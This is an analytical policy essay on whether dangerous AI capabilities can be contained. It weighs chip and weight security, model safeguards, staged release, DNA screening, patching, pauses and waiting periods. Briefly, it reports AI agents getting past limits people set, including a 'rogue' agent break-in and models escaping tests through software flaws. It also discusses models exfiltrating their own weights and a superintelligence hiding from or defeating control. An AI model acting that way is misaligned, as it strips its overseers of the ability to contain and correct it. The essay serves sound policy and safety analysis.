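Leaks at different companies are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use the same cloud providers and much of the same software, and the same foreign intelligence agencies target them. These shared weaknesses make leaks cluster. If every leak came from a flaw that exposed all ten companies at once, and each company still had a 2% yearly risk, the chance of any leak within five years would be only about 10%, but a leak would expose all ten models. A leak might also prompt the other companies to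 improve their security, lowering their risk in later years.

The calculation also counts every leak as equally bad, but a leak matters much less when the model is old. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and described the model as old, and little harm seems to have followed. If open-weight models match a frontier model within six months, someone who steals it after a year gains almost nothing they couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model. Defenders will also have had a year to fix the flaws that the model can find.

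So the risk that matters most is a leak during a model's first few months. With ten holders, a 2% yearly risk and a six-month lead, that chance is about 10%:

*1 − 0.98^(10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10*

At these rates, a dangerous capability is much more likely to spread because a developer publishes a comparable model than because somebody steals the original. If developers stopped publishing models of a certain kind, leaks would become the main way their capabilities spread, and an old model could stay valuable to criminals for years. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would also stay dangerous for as long as people lacked protection against that pathogen, even after better models appeared.

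One failure is enough to end full control, by definition. Whether it also causes a disaster depends on the capability involved, because defenders can patch vulnerable software but have no such quick fix for a pathogen.

### The case for control

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that control over possession can last. About eighty years after the first bomb, nine states have them. Countries couldn't easily get plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even after the knowledge needed to design a bomb had spread. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had a credible design.

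Advanced chips could play the same role for AI. Their supply depends on a few companies, a tighter bottleneck than uranium ever had. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard benchmarks, which suggests that controlling chips would mean controlling much of what determines capability.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part nonproliferation strategy aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. They address the great powers separately, through deterrence.

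The first lever is compute security, which means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Licences and reports of every resale would track the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would show that they were still in the data centre. Firmware updates could add location checks and networking limits to existing chips without a hardware redesign.

The second is information security, which protects model weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want defences strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle. They consider keeping out a superpower implausible. Doing so could take years of extreme effort, and it would drive away talent, because at most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. They worry more about deliberate publication, and propose an international agreement never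 to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI safeguards, the third lever, limit what people can do with a model they access through its developer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and checks who its customers are. A virologist with a good reason could get access that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their model to cause great harm.

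Compute security and information security limit who can possess advanced AI, and safeguards mostly limit how people use it. Hendrycks and colleagues add separate measures to control how a model behaves, such as cutting it off from outside networks and monitoring it for deception.

Some evidence suggests that the levers work. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the tricks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against protected Claude models, though Amazon researchers had reportedly found another way round Anthropic's safeguards in June. While access to Mythos Preview was restricted, defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, though they have been slow to fix them.

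The lag could also change. It is short because perhaps a dozen companies choose to publish strong models, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that even a committed publisher will wait if it sees a reason. If those companies agreed to hold back one narrow class of model, the lag for that class could grow considerably. Their governments have an incentive to support such an agreement. The United States once paid to secure Russian nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to have it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think China could see untracked chips in the same way.

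None of this amounts to full control, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their strategy, the best-known case for AI nonproliferation, "layers multiple defenses rather than demand airtight safety guarantees", so they accept that some attempts will get past these defenses.

### Toner's objection

Toner agrees that terrorists might one day use AI to attack power grids or make bioweapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks a serious attempt to deny them access to AI forever would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

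Her argument extends the uranium comparison. If a small bomb took less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment, inspectors could at first watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more intrusive and less effective each year. Nuclear technology hasn't developed like this, but an AI task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop just a couple of years later.

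Chip controls can't stop somebody with eight processors in a basement, as Toner points out, but they can limit how many countries build clusters with hundreds of thousands of them. MIRI's treaty drafters, who want a strict limit, make a similar concession about consumer computers.

The evidence supports Toner on the direction of costs, and it is hard to see how a free society could police home computers for long. She still favours limited delays, because they create what she calls an adaptation buffer, a period for preparing defences. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation also want only a delay of a year or two but describe it as if it were permanent. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues, however, as wanting nonproliferation to last.

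Toner also limits her argument in two ways. She is pessimistic about society's chances of adapting if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Her argument is also about people misusing AI, and she has much less confidence that society could adapt to systems that escape human control.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on concentrated power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation more broadly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and see no need for exceptional restrictions. Like Toner, they think enforcement would become harder as training got cheaper. They also think nonproliferation could make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products depend on them, and one flaw affects them all. The policy also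 gives those companies and their regulators a lot of power, and leaves everyone else with less practice at defending themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much about misuse. A model that helps write a persuasive email usually has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The email service can check where the links lead and how many strangers received the email, so they would put the main defences there.

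That argument works well for fraud and much hacking, but it is less convincing for biology, where fewer defences stand between the attacker and the victim. It also depends on slow change. Hospitals may not have decades to adjust when the best open model for hacking goes from helping with parts of an attack to building whole attacks within a year.

Supporters of open models can point to Hugging Face, which used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a break-in in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals don't.

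In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that history gives little hope of containing a technology this useful, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He also argues that people must contain it anyway, because uncontained AI and biotechnology could lead to catastrophe, while the surveillance needed to prevent one could lead to tyranny. These claims would conflict if he meant complete containment, since people can't have a duty to do the impossible. But the measures he recommends, such as audits, alliances and using chip chokepoints to buy time, don't require perfection. Read as a case for getting as much control as possible, his position is consistent and not far from Toner's.

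### When the material can act

Uranium doesn't move unless somebody moves it, so guarding a store of it against thieves solves most of the problem. An AI system, however, may act by itself. AI systems have already got past limits that people set for them, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, which Baptista and Chen attribute to a "rogue OpenAI agent".

That makes control over behaviour different from anything in the nuclear regime. A developer has to guard against outsiders stealing the weights and against the model copying them out itself. Ordinary security is a poor fit because a model that does research or writes a company's software needs broad access to be useful. A company could cut a model off from every network and have people review each action. But thorough human review would slow the machine to human speed, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so a company in a race has a strong reason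 to review less.

Some people conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence built with present methods to pursue goals that nobody chose and to be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. If they are right, one careless developer is enough to cause disaster, however careful the others are, and a ban that covers only some countries protects nobody.

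The conclusion follows if the premises are right, but both are disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would give a system so much power, and think people can deny it the access it would need. Others expect the first very capable systems to make mistakes that developers can catch, or expect rival AI systems to help contain one that goes wrong. Nobody has tested these claims on the kind of system that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and if a test failed, there might be no chance to run another.

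Stopping superintelligence everywhere would at first be easier than keeping hacking tools from criminals, because superintelligence is a frontier target. As long as the first such system needs an enormous cluster, governments only have to monitor the largest data centres, which they can find, and persuade the few states and companies that own them. But if research kept making training cheaper, superintelligence would become a fixed-capability target too, and a ban would face the difficulty Toner describes. MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as clusters.

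## What policy follows when containment is partial

Partial controls can still delay the spread of a dangerous capability, limit how many people have it and make it more expensive to get. A leak is also less likely when fewer people have it.

Cost and difficulty matter because most attackers have limited money and skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Nobody caught the disease, because the cult had grown a strain that vets use as a vaccine. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, but the nerve agent was impure, and a purer batch would probably have killed many more. An AI model that could help attackers find such mistakes would remove some of this protection, so keeping it from groups like this for even a few years has some value.

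Arms control has mostly worked in this incomplete way. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre place most agreements somewhere between full success and failure. Even the chemical weapons ban has had violators, and the treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles worked for a time before they collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre think attempts to "bottle up" AI are unlikely to succeed, but that governments might still agree to ban some military uses. They also find that states most often accept limits on weapons that aren't especially valuable to them. By the same logic, governments should find it easier to agree on a rule against publishing models with expert virology skills than on one against publishing good programming models, which far more businesses want.

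Some arrangements, however, fail all at once. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. Chip controls can keep working after a shipment gets through, but an agreement that depends on mutual restraint may not survive one violation, even an accidental one.

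### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the spread, mainly by keeping the weights of their newest models private. Researchers can also forecast a capability before it arrives, so that defenders start sooner. AI companies already run "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

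In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to start the buffer for that capability. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so that buffer may already be over.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is a buffer at all. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Chips had come to do more work per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. Put simply:

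*Operations available = money spent × operations per dollar*

*Performance = what the best algorithms can achieve with those operations*

Better chips or algorithms make a given capability cheaper, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The largest developers also get more capability from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. Large developers therefore usually reach new capabilities first, while others are still catching up to earlier ones.

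Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears, and the cost falls threefold each year. A company with $100 million could reproduce it after about two years, and a group with $1 million after a little over six. By then the leader's $1 billion would buy as much as $1 trillion did at the start. In practice, open-weight models catch up in months, because some well-funded developers give away what they have trained and learn from the leaders' models. The buffer is short partly because of those decisions, which companies and governments can change.

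The pattern has exceptions. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives much advantage. If a dangerous skill had a similar ceiling, followers would catch up completely, and defenders couldn't rely on having the better model. Some specialised tools also need very little compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, took about a thousandth as much as OpenAI's GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a compute threshold set for frontier models would miss them.

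### Longer delay or faster defence

Imagine that a new hacking ability spreads nine months after it first appears, and that defences against it take 14 months to build and install. Attackers then have five months in which the ability is common and the defences aren't ready:

*Months of exposure = months until defences are ready − months until the ability spreads*

| Policy | Ability spreads | Defences ready | Exposure |
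|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 9 | Month 14 | 5 months |
| Delay the spread by 4 months | Month 13 | Month 14 | 1 month |
| Forecast the ability and start 3 months early | Month 9 | Month 11 | 2 months |
| Build defences twice as fast | Month 9 | Month 7 | None, with 2 months to spare |
| Delay the spread and build twice as fast | Month 13 | Month 7 | None, with 6 months to spare |

Building defences twice as fast helps more than a four-month delay if they would otherwise take more than eight months to build, but it may cost far more or be impossible. A software company can hire more engineers, but a vaccine trial has to follow people for months regardless of funding. Delay also postpones dangers that nobody has identified yet, but it achieves nothing if defenders wait for the first attacks before they start work.

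### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to use a buffer when it restricted Mythos Preview to defenders. About 50 organisations had access at first, and the company added about 150 more in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A week later the company released one underlying model in two versions, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable is for everyone and passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos is for selected defenders and lacks some of those safeguards. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Biomedical organisations can also apply for the latest Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

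Early access mainly addresses attacks on software, and it has worked best where defenders control their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Separately, businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have been much slower to fix what Mythos found. Anthropic chose these examples, and they don't show how many attacks the fixes prevented.

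Early access does little directly for a small hospital. The hospital benefits when its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates, and those two steps can take much longer than finding the flaws.

How long defenders keep their advantage depends partly on the safeguards in the public version. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after the US government forced both models offline in June, Anthropic added a filter to Fable that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that prompted the order. That figure covers one known technique, and attackers will look for others.

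Strict filters also turn away honest users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were catching too many harmless requests. Anthropic still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so some of the scientists who would develop treatments need special permission to use the model fully.

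### Staged release

A developer can also widen public access in steps and look for misuse before each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November. Two graduate students had reproduced the largest version by August. When OpenAI released that version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

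*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens Anthropic's handling of Mythos to this episode because both companies promoted safety worries while withholding a model. The comparison is fair about the publicity but less so about the evidence, since OpenAI had only predicted harm from GPT-2, whereas Anthropic reported in May 2026 that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had confirmed 1,587 of the flaws that Mythos rated as serious. Still, the students' success shows that a staged release lasts only until somebody else publishes something similar.

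Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could still be released openly. For a riskier one, a developer could let researchers with proven credentials download the weights, much as scientists apply for medical data from UK Biobank. It could instead let them experiment with the model on the developer's own computers, without receiving the weights. This is much safer, since even weights shared only with approved researchers can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did.

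Staged release is most useful against dangers that testers missed and users discover. For that to work, publishing the weights should be the last step, because nobody can recall them afterward.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a virus still needs the genetic material, and one way to get it is to order DNA from a company that makes it. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening these orders, which can stop an attacker even after the knowledge has spread. The company compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Members of an industry group have done this voluntarily since 2009.

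Screening is meant to stop small groups from causing mass harm, but tests have found serious gaps in it. In a study released in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the FBI's approval to send 38 companies disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of those companies, 36 supplied the pieces.

A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed the DNA that encodes them. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, as security researchers do with a flaw in a program. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The study was a computer simulation, and nobody made the toxins. The improvement is encouraging, but the remaining 3% is still worrying because a single success might be enough to cause harm.

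The larger gap is that a customer can go to a company that doesn't screen. A 2024 US framework tried to discourage this by requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that do. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Requiring every seller to screen by law would also cover buyers without federal funding, who presumably include most terrorists.

### Faster patching and incident reports

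Patching defends against attacks on software. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, for example, spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and installing the fix in time would have protected their computers.

Defenders now have less time to install a fix. Publishing a fix helps attackers work out where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital that tests updates for a month can no longer count on attackers being slow. Automatic updates would protect many users, and paying maintainers would reduce the open-source backlog. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as multi-factor authentication.

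Incident reports are more useful for dealing with accidents and early signs that a developer is losing control of a model. The best evidence for them is indirect and comes from aviation. In the late 1990s American airlines, manufacturers and officials began working together to analyse safety data and choose improvements. By 2008 the risk of dying on a US commercial flight had fallen by 83%, though better equipment and training also contributed. In AI, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to discover incidents of its own.

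Amodei wants the law to require more than reports. His proposals include "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would help because a company can't report an incident it failed to notice, and may not want to report one that embarrasses it. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

### Detecting outbreaks and keeping stockpiles

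If somebody did release an engineered virus, even a few days' warning could make a large difference. When infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means that the response starts with one thirty-second as many cases:

*2^(15 ÷ 3) = 32*

In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city had developed paralysis from it, and offered a booster vaccine to every child there aged one to nine. This is good evidence that monitoring sewage works for viruses that laboratories already know how to find. An engineered virus might not match any existing test. Laboratories could instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unusual, but that costs more and may miss a virus that is still rare.

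Stockpiles protect people until a vaccine is ready. Good masks are especially useful because they work against any airborne germ, including one nobody has seen before. Governments tend to neglect stockpiles between emergencies. The US national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and didn't replace most of them. In early 2020 it held about 12 million, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

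Toner would add treatments that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly increase production of a new vaccine. She offers these as a sketch and notes that she isn't a biosecurity expert. All of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so governments can justify the cost without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### Pauses as bought time

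Pausing AI development could give people more time to prepare for any of these dangers, including those for which nobody has a defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. At the end of November he revealed a delay in training Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay runs from November to January, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

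Delaying a training run by six weeks may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

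The estimate measures only the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its weights better, the improvements will keep protecting the model long afterwards. The delay should therefore also be judged by how much harder the weights are to steal in January than in November, though outsiders can't yet measure this.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project expects this to achieve more than the training delay, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

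| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
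| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The estimates are uncertain, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they come from one forecasting model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also quote Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of about four months is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

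Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to reduce the risks of AI. Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he values its benefits and doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for years by itself without losing its lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right about the time needed, waiting periods at American companies are mainly useful as practice.

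A pause by the leading company could also shorten the adaptation buffer. If its followers carry on, they reach the same capabilities as soon as they would have anyway, but defenders get the leader's model later. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about leaders who put safety ahead of capability. They expect a joint pause to work only while few developers have the dangerous capability, because falling costs gradually let more developers acquire it.

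Another question is who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that these tools don't yet exist. Building them would take time too, so governments would have to start before they were sure they wanted a pause.

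### Where defence can't keep up

Resilience depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers without imposing intolerable burdens, and in biology they may not. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. An attacker needs only one agent that works, while health services have to identify it, develop a treatment and get that treatment to everyone at risk. Some defences would also be too intrusive. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for example, might require monitoring their private messages.

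This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone. It strengthens the case for withholding the narrow class of models that would help most with biological attacks, though it doesn't make full containment any more achievable. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities before they appear, which makes sense given how quickly the buffer can run out.

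Resilience offers even less against a superintelligent system that escapes human control. Patching and monitoring help with current models, which have broken out of tests through ordinary software flaws. But a far more capable system could find flaws that nobody had patched, or hide until it was too late to stop it. Defenders might want to use their own advanced models against it, but those could be hard to control for the same reasons. Toner notes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

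### Resilience as an excuse for release

A developer could also publish a dangerous model and tell everyone else to adapt. It would gain users and attention, while hospitals and power companies paid for the defences. Toner's argument doesn't support doing this, because the buffer she describes exists only while frontier developers keep their weights private. No open-weight model has yet caused a catastrophe, but Özcan and colleagues warn against treating that as evidence of safety, since the models keep getting more capable.

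One way to prevent the excuse is to tie release to defences that people have already installed. In the invented example, a developer that cited defences planned for month 14 to justify publishing in month nine would cause the full five months of exposure. A regulator could instead make the developer wait until an independent survey found that most critical systems had the necessary updates. For biology, it might make the developer wait until nearly every DNA company had screening in place. Some models might never meet such a condition, and Özcan and colleagues accept that certain capabilities may never be safe to release openly.

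Delaying the publication of a model can help defenders even if a foreign competitor later publishes a similar one. If the competitor is four months behind, waiting gives defenders four months that they would lose if the leader published at once. Sometimes waiting only loses the leader customers because a competitor publishes anyway, which is a reason to seek agreements among the few developers able to publish such models.

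### Matching tools to harms

The right mix of measures depends mostly on whether people can recover from the harm and how many chances they get to stop it:

| Harm | Most useful measures | Value of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable harm, such as fraud and most hacking | Early access for defenders, patching, backups | Gives defenders some extra months |
| Mass harm by small groups, such as an engineered pandemic | Withholding the most dangerous models, DNA screening, outbreak detection, stockpiles | High, because one success could kill many people |
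| Loss of control during development | Embedded evaluators, incident reports, waiting periods, limits on training and automated research | Highest, because there may be no second chance |

For recoverable harm, governments can accept fairly wide access to AI and put most of their effort into defence, because victims can restore data and replace money, and widely available models help defenders too. Whether harm is recoverable depends on the damage rather than the technology, however. A cyberattack that cut off a region's electricity for weeks could kill many people, so a model that made such attacks easy would need stricter treatment than one that only wrote convincing scam emails.

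No single measure is reliable enough to protect against mass harm by small groups. Developers can refuse to publish a model with expert virology skills, but somebody may steal it or build another. DNA screening could then stop some attackers from getting materials, and sewage monitoring and masks could limit deaths if an attack went ahead. Governments should probably prioritize DNA screening and masks, since both are useful whichever model an attacker uses and neither requires watching what people do on their computers.

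A developer can lose control of a model while still building it, so safeguards have to apply before the model reaches the public. Evaluators need to test a model before its developer uses it widely for research. Governments need the power to slow the work if the tests go badly. If the slowdown has to last longer than one country's lead, they also need an agreement with other countries. For now, governments would only have to deal with the few companies that can train the most capable systems, but that number will grow as training gets cheaper.
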